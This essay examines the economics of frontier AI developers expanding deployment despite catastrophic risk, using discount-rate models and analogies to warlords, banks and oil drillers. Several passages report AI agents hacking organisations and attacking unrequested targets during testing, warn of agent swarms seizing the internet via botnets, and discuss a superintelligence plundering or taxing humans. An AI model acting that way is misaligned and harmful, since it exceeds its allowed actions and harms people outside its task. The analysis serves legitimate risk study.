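# Why frontier AI developers may expand deployment despite catastrophic risk

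## What does an AI developer gain, and what does it risk, by expanding deployment?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems answer questions, write software and increasingly act as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies earn money by selling access to them. Some of their executives warn that these systems, or slightly stronger ones, could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm too large for any firm to pay for, up to human extinction. A company's incentive to hold back a profitable system depends on how much it would earn from deployment and how much of the possible loss would fall on others.

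### The kinds of deployment

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, and expanding deployment means giving the system more users, more permissions or more autonomy. The most visible form is public release, which lets anyone who signs up use the system. A developer can also widen access gradually, offering a model to a few chosen customers before opening the service to everyone. Added autonomy is harder to see from outside because the model and the customers stay the same. But the agent may now change files, spend money or work for hours without a person approving each step, which increases the damage it could do.

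Companies also use their systems themselves. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how this differs from serving customers: staff have privileged access, the system may run in a different configuration from the one on sale, and outsiders learn of a problem only if the company discloses it. Customers who find a fault in a public product can complain, and companies often respond.

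### What the developer gains

The most obvious gain is revenue. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Five customers supplied a quarter of that revenue, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent more than $2.50 on computing in early 2025 but less than 50 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The company is not yet steadily profitable, though. It made $974 million from operations in that quarter and lost $567 million in the next, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

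A developer gains more from customers than what they currently pay. A business that has built its work around one model has some reason to stay with it. Its use also produces records of where the model fails and how people abuse it, which the developer can study when building the next model. How far the developer may train on those records depends on its terms with the customer. Growth in use also persuades investors to fund the next model. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

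Developers also gain from using their models internally, because the models can automate the work of AI researchers, which Stix and colleagues describe as the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies. A developer that is ahead can then use its lead to get further ahead, and may even prefer to keep its best system away from customers. There is some evidence that AI is speeding up this work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of this to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can therefore gain from expanding deployment internally without changing its public products.

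### What can go wrong

Misuse is harm that a person does with the system, such as using it to break into computers or to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the system pursues something its developer did not intend and people cannot stop it. An accident at scale is an ordinary error that does great damage because thousands of copies make it before anyone notices. These categories overlap in practice, since an agent with wide permissions can do much the same damage by following a criminal's instructions, misreading a goal or making a simple mistake.

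Smaller failures have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins in August and September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. All of these happened while the developers or their contractors were testing the systems, so they are stronger evidence about the developers' own use of AI than about customers' use of it. They also caused little damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges this about the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written that September, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm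 behaving the same way might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after that essay. Two months later the company listed its shares, with a prospectus that includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the things investors should weigh, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei sees no contradiction, because he thinks a careful company that stays out of the field leaves it to careless ones and to authoritarian states, and that the danger depends on how developers build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He may be right, but that leaves open what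 a company will do when the safer choice is less profitable.

### The basic terms

Economists use a few terms to describe such choices, and a hypothetical firm can illustrate them. Suppose the firm earns $10 billion a year and expects to do so indefinitely.

The firm values money now more than the same amount later, and its **discount rate** is the yearly rate at which it marks down future profits. At 10 per cent, $110 next year has a **present value** of $100. A profit of $10 billion every year forever has a present value of $100 billion, because $100 billion invested at 10 per cent would yield $10 billion a year. The present value of all the firm's future profits is its **future stake**, which it loses if a catastrophe or bankruptcy ends the firm.

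The **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives about a 9.6 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years. The total is slightly below 10 per cent because each year's 1 per cent applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. In these terms, Amodei's objection to the dice is that a developer can raise or lower the hazard rate.

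An **externality** is a cost of a firm's decision that falls on others. If a factory saves $1 million by dumping waste that costs fishermen downstream $5 million, the externality is $5 million. **Limited liability** is the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. Somebody who paid $1,000 for shares loses at most $1,000, however much harm the company does. Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover the exposure for the largest harms.

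### Whom does deployment pay?

People who argue about whether AI companies have an incentive to be careful often have different beneficiaries in mind. Deployment may benefit the firm, the people who make the decision, or society as a whole. It can benefit one of these without benefiting the others, even when everyone involved agrees on the size of the risk.

Suppose the invented firm is considering a wider deployment that would raise the hazard rate from zero to 1 per cent a year. If a catastrophe would end the firm, it would then have a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year. The firm still discounts profit by a factor of 1.1 a year, so a dollar of profit due in one year is worth 0.99/1.1 = 0.9 of a dollar today, a dollar due in two years is worth 0.81, and so on. These values add up to 9, compared with 10 without the hazard. If yearly profit stayed at $10 billion, the future stake would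 shrink from $100 billion to $90 billion.

The firm expects deployment to raise its profit. If profit rises by 20 per cent, to $12 billion a year, the stake becomes $108 billion and the firm gains by deploying. If profit rises by only 5 per cent, the stake is $94.5 billion, and a firm that considers its whole future should decline to deploy.

The people who decide may still accept the risk for a 5 per cent gain. Suppose a manager plans to sell her shares in a year, and buyers look at profits and ignore the risk. Her shares gain 5 per cent, and she bears the 1 per cent annual risk for only one year. Companies try to keep their founders and employees invested for longer, with mixed success. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, while a trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders must keep their shares for up to a year after the listing, but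 other employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day, according to The Tech Portal.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction may still choose to deploy it, and money is only part of the reason. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model to date or call off the project, and who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. If the person values humanity's future at ten times their own career, a 1 per cent chance of losing that future is as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project may set their career back by more than that. The temptation to deploy grows if the person believes that a rival will deploy anyway.

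The example rests partly on the assumption that the harm is decades away. Amodei's timeline of six to twelve months would weaken it, because the decision-makers would then expect to live through the damage. Still, high estimates of the danger do not lead all employees to leave. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one Anthropic researcher quit in protest and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. Some who stay presumably think, as Amodei does, that their presence lowers the risk, so their staying is weak evidence that they accept the danger for the pay.

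The calculation changes again when it includes everyone. If a catastrophe would cost other people $10 trillion, a hazard rate of 1 per cent means an expected loss of $100 billion in the first year alone, compared with $2 billion of extra profit in the case where deployment was worthwhile for the firm. Customers gain too, perhaps greatly if the system helps to cure diseases, but their benefit would have to approach $100 billion a year for deployment to be worthwhile for society as a whole. Customers also face a conflict between private and common interest. AI Impacts imagines a client choosing between a $10,000 human lawyer and a $100 AI lawyer, while believing that systems like the AI lawyer are slowly disempowering humanity. The client chooses the AI lawyer because one person's choice adds so little to the danger.

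### Building a stronger system and keeping an old one in use

Building risk is the chance that making a more capable system leads to catastrophe. Thieves may steal the new system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or the system may escape control during training or testing. Use risk is the chance that running an existing system leads to catastrophe. It accumulates for as long as the system runs, and the developer can reduce it by withdrawing permissions or shutting the service down. An existing system has an operating record, which a new one lacks, but a short record shows little about rare disasters. A system with a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without one, and a system with a tenth of that risk has a 99.9 per cent chance.

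A firm has different incentives for withdrawing a product and delaying its next model, because withdrawal loses revenue now, whereas delay leaves current sales alone but loses position later. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, but kept its existing models available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's shares still closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to ABC News, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the same day's close, so it is hard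 to tell from the rise how investors judged the delay.

After training a model, a developer still has to decide whether to sell it and how to use it in-house. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, at a cost that Amodei acknowledged, while it continued to update the Mythos and Fable models it already offered. Anthropic now also means to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Such research combines the risks of deployment and development, because the developer is using its current model to build the next one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the law Amodei proposes would treat these decisions separately, letting regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release.

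### Two rival expectations

A firm with much to lose might be expected to be careful, because a catastrophe would destroy its future stake. The larger the stake, the more the firm should spend to protect it. Even a lesser accident at a competitor could bring public backlash and stricter rules for the whole industry, a danger that Anthropic mentions to its investors, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A wealthy firm can also better afford to delay. Hindustan Times reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its resolve. A promise made on that day is weak evidence, but the argument behind it is reasonable, and economists have found versions of it elsewhere.

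Others expect the opposite, that a firm earning a lot from a product will not hold it back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a handful of unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and considers this likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei concedes much of this. Quartz noted that he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap" in an earlier essay. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a line that the blogger thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

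A profitable product gives an AI developer more future profit to protect, but it also increases the revenue the developer loses each month it holds the product back. The developer's profits come largely from selling the systems that carry the danger, so reducing the risk means giving up some of the profit that caution is meant to protect. Large profits would favour caution more clearly if the danger came from a sideline the developer could drop. Whether they favour caution or expansion here depends on how much profit the developer would keep if it slowed down.

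## Does a large, long-lived stake make a firm deploy more carefully?

The case for expecting caution from a rich AI developer rests on the old economic idea that people look after whatever will keep paying them. Economists have applied this idea to warlords, banks and makers of branded goods, but in each setting it depends on conditions that an AI developer only partly meets.

### Bandits who stay

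In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China. They taxed heavily and kept much of the money for themselves, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why. A bandit who passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind, and villagers who expect this produce little. A bandit who holds the territory can take a share every year, and he collects more in total if he leaves the villagers enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and providing order. Olson calls him a stationary bandit and compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

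A ruler restrains himself when he has an encompassing interest, a share of total output large enough that he also loses when output falls. The larger his share, the more he restrains himself. A ruler who receives a third of national income will raise taxes until one more dollar of revenue would reduce that income by three dollars, because his third of the loss then cancels his gain. In general, a ruling group stops taking when each extra dollar it gains reduces society's income by the reciprocal of its share. A lobby that represents 1 per cent of a country's income can profit from a favour until the country loses a hundred times what the lobby receives. At the other extreme, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority with a large enough fraction of market income redistributes nothing to itself and provides an ideal level of public goods.

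The argument also depends on the ruler having a long time horizon. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and by defaulting on his debts. If he has no reason to care about later output, he behaves like a roving bandit, whatever his title. Olson therefore thinks the cry "long live the king" makes sense, because subjects gain when a king expects to reign for decades and leave the throne to his son. The king can promise never to confiscate anything, but no court has the power to make him keep that promise.

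*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones. It objects that Olson treats them as something like profit-maximisers, and offers Stalin and Mao as counter-examples. Olson himself attributes most of the social harm done by autocrats to their desire for military power, prestige and territory. A company with shareholders is probably closer to a profit-maximiser than Stalin was. But an executive who wants above all to be the first to build a new kind of AI has a similar desire, and the prospect of future profits would do little to restrain it.

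*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) applies Olson's argument to AI, but its bandit is a superintelligent system, not the company that built it. The system is far stronger than people, gives their welfare no weight and wants things they produce. If people can punish theft, it trades with them. If they cannot punish theft but can flee to rival systems, it takes less so that they stay. If they can do neither, it must choose between plunder and regular taxation. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, s the little it can take in each period after that, T the tax it collects each period if it taxes instead, and δ the present value of a dollar due next period. Taxation yields at least as much as plunder when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, the system taxes as long as a dollar next period is worth at least 67 cents today.

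Thompson expects a system without a natural lifespan to be that patient, and warns that training AI to be short-sighted, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful system more predatory. The argument's weak point is its assumption that human output stays valuable. Thompson argues that the system would have better uses for its time than routine production. This shows that human work could be useful to the system, but not that it would be worth more than the land and energy people need to live.

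### Banks and brand names

Banks resemble AI developers more closely than warlords do, because they too can profit from risks whose worst losses fall on others. A bank's shareholders keep the gains when risky loans pay off, but if bad loans make the bank insolvent, a deposit insurer repays its customers. This gives an insured bank a reason to gamble as much as regulators allow. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that an insolvent bank also loses its charter, the licence to operate, and with it the profits it would have earned later. A valuable charter can therefore make a bank extremely cautious, but as the charter loses value, gambling is more likely to be the better strategy.

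*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and no great prospects. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because they would lose very little if the bank failed. The start-up then becomes its industry's leader and a lucrative long-term customer. The owners now have future profits to protect, so they probably avoid further risky lending and add to the bank's capital. Those future profits are the bank's stake, which economists call charter value or franchise value.

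The FirstRisk example takes the firm's good fortune as given. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, instead derives the value of a bank's charter from the bank's own choices. The bank is worth its expected profit in the current period plus its value next period if it stays open, discounted by one period and multiplied by the chance that it stays open. Under perfect competition there are no excess profits, so the charter is worth nothing and the threat of closure does not deter risk-taking. A bank with market power has a reason to be prudent, but a modest rise in interest rates or a modest loss of market power can make it switch abruptly from the safe policy to the risky one. Suarez offers this as a possible explanation for the sudden wave of American bank failures in the 1980s. Bank records from that period, like the records of oil-well owners,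 make it possible to test the argument.

*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* also presents a theoretical challenge to this idea. In its model, thinner margins bring a bank so close to failure that it may choose safer loans to survive. The banks are still less stable overall, because the direct harm from lower margins outweighs the benefit of the extra prudence.

Customers can enforce care too. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a manufacturer keeps promises about quality that no court will enforce because customers pay it more than its costs on each sale, and it would lose all those future earnings if they caught it cheating. Suppose a manufacturer earns $1 million a year above its costs and discounts at 5 per cent. Those future earnings are worth $20 million today, so the manufacturer stays honest as long as a single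 round of cheating would bring in less than that. If competition has driven the price down to cost, the manufacturer has no such earnings to lose, so it cheats.

A manufacturer that expects to grow has more reason to keep quality high, because it has more future sales to lose. This incentive disappears if everyone knows which year will be its last. The manufacturer will cheat in that year because it has no later sales at stake, so customers will pay only for the lowest quality. It then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Uncertainty about the final date can preserve the incentive. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which manufacturer made each product. If they do not, one manufacturer's bad product reduces every manufacturer's sales, and the culprit bears only part of the loss. An AI developer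 whose accident brought stricter rules on the whole industry would be in a similar position.

*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) criticises Klein and Leffler's argument because it assumes buyers know what quality costs to produce. AI raises a more basic difficulty. Klein and Leffler's customers discover bad quality by using the product. A business can discover that a model writes faulty code, but not that it carries a 2 per cent yearly hazard of catastrophe, because in most years no catastrophe occurs. Repeat sales may therefore give a developer a reason to fix everyday faults but almost no reason to reduce the largest danger. The remaining deterrent, like the bank's, is the chance that a catastrophe would also end the firm.

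### A model of the choice

The banking model applies to an AI developer with little change. Let q be the level of deployment, p(q) the yearly profit, h(q) the hazard rate, r the discount rate, and V the firm's value, which is its future stake. Assume that a catastrophe permanently ends the firm's profits, and that yearly profit and the hazard rate stay constant as long as q does.

Over a short time t the firm earns pt. Afterwards it still has its stake unless a catastrophe has occurred, which has probability ht, and the delay reduces the stake's present value by a fraction rt. If t is very short, this gives

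V = pt + (1 − rt − ht)V.

The V on each side cancels, leaving pt = (r + h)Vt, and so

V = p/(r + h).

The hazard rate affects the result exactly as the discount rate does. For the earlier firm, with profits of $10 billion a year, a 1 per cent hazard and a 10 per cent discount rate, the formula gives $90.9 billion instead of $90 billion, because the firm no longer has to survive to the end of a year to collect any of that year's profit.

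Now suppose the firm deploys slightly more widely. Yearly profit rises by p′(q) and the hazard rate by h′(q), where the prime marks the increase for each small addition to q. The added hazard costs the firm h′(q)V a year, the extra chance of losing the stake multiplied by the stake. So the firm expands until

p′(q) = h′(q)V.

Setting the derivative of p/(r + h) to zero gives the same rule. It identifies the best level of deployment if each further step adds less profit than the one before and at least as much danger. Otherwise the firm may jump between extremes, as Suarez's bank does.

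A choice between two policies shows how this works. Under restricted release the firm serves a limited group of customers, earns $20 billion a year and runs a hazard of 0.5 per cent. Under wide release it earns $30 billion at a hazard of 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and the firm's value under each policy depends on its discount rate:

| Discount rate | Value under restricted release | Value under wide release |
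|---|---|---|
| 10% | $190 billion | $250 billion |
| 5% | $364 billion | $429 billion |
| 2.5% | $667 billion | $667 billion |
| 2% | $800 billion | $750 billion |

The firm chooses wide release at a discount rate of 10 per cent and restricted release at 2 per cent, with the switch at 2.5 per cent. Under the marginal rule, it compares the extra $10 billion a year from wide release with the expected loss from 1.5 percentage points of added hazard. At 10 per cent the firm is worth $190 billion, so the expected loss is less than $3 billion a year. At 2 per cent it is worth $800 billion, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year, which exceeds the extra income.

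A firm with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent is very patient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, report that macroeconomic models typically use about 5 per cent, and that a meta-analysis of experiments put the average person's rate at about 33 per cent. Neither is a company's rate, but this firm would choose wide release at either. The switching point depends on how hazardous wide release is, and even an impatient firm would hold back if the hazard were high enough. At a 10 per cent discount rate, wide release remains the better policy for the firm until its hazard reaches 5.75 per cent a year, or roughly a 44 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

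### Size, growth and rivals

If every profit in the example were ten times larger, the firm would have ten times as much to lose, but it would also gain ten times as much from wide release, so it would still switch policies at 2.5 per cent. A large stake is therefore not in itself a reason to expect caution. The length of the firm's horizon does matter. Size matters only if the stake grows while the extra profit from wide release does not, for instance because the firm also earns money from a business that carries no catastrophic risk.

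The ratio of a firm's stake to its current profit is a better measure than the size of the stake alone. With these hazards, and if wide release raises profit by 50%, the firm prefers restricted release once its stake exceeds about 33 times its yearly profit under restricted release. A young company that earns little can pass that threshold if investors expect its profit to grow, although growth also changes the calculation.

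If profit grows by a fraction g every year, the firm is worth p/(r + h − g). Growth offsets discounting, so a firm that discounts at 10 per cent and expects 8 per cent growth for ever restricts release, just as a firm without growth would if it discounted at 2 per cent. No firm grows for ever, but temporary growth has a similar effect while it lasts. Suppose profit grows at 30 per cent a year, continuously compounded, for ten years and then stays level, with a discount rate of 10 per cent. The firm is worth at least $2.35 trillion at the start, because wide release throughout would yield that much. At that point, an added hazard of 1.5 percentage points would cost it more than $35 billion a year, against $10 billion of extra profit. The firm should therefore restrict release early on and expand as its growth runs out.

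That conclusion assumes that restricted release does not slow growth, which is doubtful for a company that grows by adding customers and giving its agents more to do. In the formula, a percentage point of growth offsets a percentage point of hazard. If wide release raised the permanent growth rate by 1.5 points, that would fully offset its extra hazard, and the firm would choose it at any discount rate for which the values remain finite. High investor expectations are therefore not a reliable sign that a developer will be careful. They give it more to protect, but if investors expect the growth to come from ever wider deployment, restraint would destroy part of the stake.

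If a competitor may take a firm's market next year, the firm should expect less future profit. The yearly chance of displacement adds to its discount rate in the same way as the yearly chance of catastrophe. The patient firm in the example, with its 2 per cent rate, switches to wide release once the chance of displacement exceeds half a per cent a year. A firm facing that risk resembles Olson's king who doubts that he will keep his throne. The law once shielded American banks from many such rivals, but between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s states and Congress lifted most limits on where banks could operate, and franchise value fell at many banks, as Demsetz and colleagues describe. An AI developer has no charter that keeps competitors out.

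A rival can also end the firm's profits by causing a catastrophe. If other developers' systems carry a 3 per cent yearly hazard whatever this firm does, the patient firm is worth $364 billion under restricted release and $429 billion under wide release, the same as if its discount rate were 5 per cent, so it returns to wide release. Restricting release still reduces the firm's own risk by as much as before, but the firm has less expected future profit to protect. This calculation treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but in practice they might respond to what the firm does.

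### When danger breeds impatience

Growiec and Prettner find a similar effect in a model of people who face two yearly risks, an individual risk of death m and a risk M that humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts next year by a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), treating both risks alike. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can hedge against their own death by having children, who will enjoy what the parent saved. In a family of constant size, m drops out and the factor is 1 − M. Having children doesn't hedge against extinction, because they would die too. Since people act on the risk they perceive, a higher perceived risk of extinction makes them less patient, and so less willing to make sacrifices now for safety later.

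Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people are convinced that a measure such as pausing the development of dangerous AI would lower the risk, they can support it and regain some of their patience.

When rivals add to the danger, a safety measure that removes only the original hazard becomes less valuable to the firm, while one that removes all the danger becomes more valuable. The patient firm earns $20 billion a year. If the only hazard is 1 per cent a year, a measure that removes it raises the firm's value from $667 billion to $1 trillion, a gain of $333 billion. If rivals add another 5 per cent that the measure does not reduce, the gain falls to $36 billion. A measure that removed the whole 6 per cent would be worth $750 billion.

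This makes the paradox narrower than its title suggests. It applies most strongly to a developer that sees its own share of the danger as small. Such a developer has a reason both to keep deploying and to want an agreement or law that binds everyone, so a company that calls for regulation while it expands need not be hypocritical. A developer that thinks most of the danger comes from its own system has a much stronger reason to slow down by itself. Warnings about AI could therefore encourage a developer to keep deploying if they make the overall danger seem greater, or to slow down if they make its own part in that danger seem greater. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker result that in a race where catastrophe would strike all contestants alike, the loss from it cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, however patient they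 are.

### What the firm leaves out

Even the patient firm considers only its own loss. If a catastrophe would also cost outsiders $10 trillion, the 1.5 points of hazard that wide release adds would cost them an expected $150 billion a year, while the firm would earn an extra $10 billion. At a 2 per cent discount rate, the firm chooses restricted release, as outsiders would want, but only because wide release adds an expected loss of $12 billion a year to its own stake. If wide release earned it an extra $15 billion, the firm would be worth $875 billion under wide release and $800 billion under restricted release. It would then expand, and outsiders would still face the expected loss of $150 billion a year.

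A firm with a stake of $800 billion would bear about 7 per cent of a total loss of $10.8 trillion. By Olson's reciprocal rule, it is therefore willing to expand until the expected loss to everyone, itself included, is 13.5 times its extra profit. For the impatient firm, worth $250 billion under wide release, the figure is 41 times. The patient firm is much more careful, but it still takes far too much risk. Restricted release has the same problem, since its 0.5 per cent hazard imposes an expected loss of $50 billion a year on outsiders while the firm earns $20 billion, before counting what customers gain. The $10 trillion assumed for the loss to outsiders is low for a category of harm that includes human extinction.

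### How far the bandit comparison goes

Olson's argument fits an AI developer in one important respect. A company that expects to sell AI for decades does better if its customers stay alive and prosperous, but it loses that reason for restraint when it expects to fail, lose its market or be overtaken. Investors who want their money back next year shorten a company's planning horizon, as a rival claimant to the throne shortens a king's. The comparison need not imply that developers steal, since their customers pay willingly and usually gain.

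A stationary bandit also has a monopoly. Olson's warlord can take less from the villagers because he keeps other bandits away, so whatever he leaves this year is there for him to tax next year. But several AI developers profit from the same society and together expose it to danger. A developer that holds back cannot be sure that the others won't cause a catastrophe anyway or take its share of the profits. Even developers with a long-term stake may therefore behave in some ways like roving bandits who share a territory.

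The king also learns from his mistakes in a way that a developer cannot. If he sets taxes too high, output falls and his revenue falls with it, so he can lower the rate. A developer that deploys too widely may see its revenue rise every year until a catastrophe occurs.

The comparison is weakest where it concerns the victims. A stationary bandit robs the same people who provide his income, so harming them reduces it. A developer's victims may never have been its customers. If terrorists used an AI system to make a biological weapon, most of those who died might live in countries where the developer sells nothing, and investigators might never learn which company's system was used, so the developer's sales could continue. Suppose that half of all possible catastrophes would leave the firm's profits intact in this way. The hazards to the firm in the example then fall by half, to 0.25 per cent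 for restricted release and 1 per cent for wide release, although the danger to everyone else is unchanged. The discount rate above which the firm prefers wide release falls from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. The patient firm, still discounting at 2 per cent, would now be worth $889 billion under restricted release and $1 trillion under wide release, so it would choose wide release.

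## What happened in other dangerous industries when firms had little to lose?

Economic theory predicts that a firm takes more risk when it has less to lose. Economists can't easily test this by experiment, so they study events, such as a court ruling or a new insurance rule, that changed what some firms stood to lose but didn't affect similar firms. The evidence supports the theory fairly well for firms that are small or close to failure, but it is much thinner for large, healthy ones.

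### Banks that lost their protection

Deposit insurance gave American banks a reason to gamble from the 1930s onwards, but serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) suspected that competition explained the timing, because it had reduced the value of bank charters. Keeley tested this on 85 large banks between 1970 and 1986, according to the working paper of the same title.

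He measured charter value by comparing a bank's market value with its book value, since investors pay more than book value for a bank they expect to earn unusually high profits. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with their own money at risk thought these banks were safer.

The result on capital is weaker than it looks because Keeley valued capital at market prices. A rise in a bank's share price therefore increases both the ratio and the capital, even if the bank does nothing differently. The interest rates are better evidence because they come from a separate market.

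Later tests have given mixed results. Demsetz and colleagues found that American banks with valuable franchises held more capital and took less risk. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks in countries with stricter regulation had lower charter values and followed riskier policies. If regulation was the cause, a rule that restricts a bank's business to make it safer can also leave it with less to lose. But some governments may have tightened their rules because their banks were already reckless, and a comparison across countries cannot fully separate the two explanations.

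Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition pushes banks towards safer loans but still leaves them less stable. If real banks behave this way, researchers who study loans could conclude that competition makes banks prudent, while those who study bank failures could conclude the opposite.

The 2008 crisis is harder to reconcile with the theory. Citigroup and the insurer AIG each earned more than $10 billion in 2006, so they had a great deal to lose, yet both needed a government rescue two years later after huge losses tied to American mortgages. Their managers may have misjudged the danger, or cared more about that year's bonus than about the firm's later profits.

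### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

The owner of an oil or gas well has to plug it when it stops producing, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small driller may not have that money, and if it goes bankrupt, it leaves the state with an "orphan" well. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, which gives it less reason to prevent that harm.

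In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy financial cover for damage beyond their own assets. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers charged more to drillers with poor safety records or little money. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only at its next yearly licence renewal, in a month the state regulator had assigned. This allowed Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) to compare firms that already had to carry cover with similar firms that did not yet have to.

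Many small firms left the industry. The table gives the percentage of firms that left in each year, counted from March, using figures that Boomhower published with the article.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

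All but the largest fifth of firms also cut output, by about 5 per cent on average, once the rule applied to them. Boomhower found no measurable drop when firms renewed their licences in the three years before or after, so the renewal itself was not the cause. Firms leaving the industry orphaned about three wells a month after the rule, down from about 16. Violations of the state's drilling rules fell by about 23 per cent.

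These environmental results rest mainly on a before-and-after comparison, so they are less certain than the figures on which firms left. Still, violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which makes a coincidence less likely. The drillers with the worst records also left, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production, so the improvement did not come only from firms becoming more careful.

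The rule did not permanently solve the problem. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 wells has to post a bond of $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* (2026). Campaigners there blame owners who sell ageing wells to ever smaller companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found a similar pattern across the United States in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and transferred wells keep producing about as much but are less likely to be plugged. Owners with much to lose can therefore get rid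 of hazardous wells by selling them to firms with little to lose.

A large company can achieve something similar without selling anything, by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average. When a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some parts of the country used to make the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

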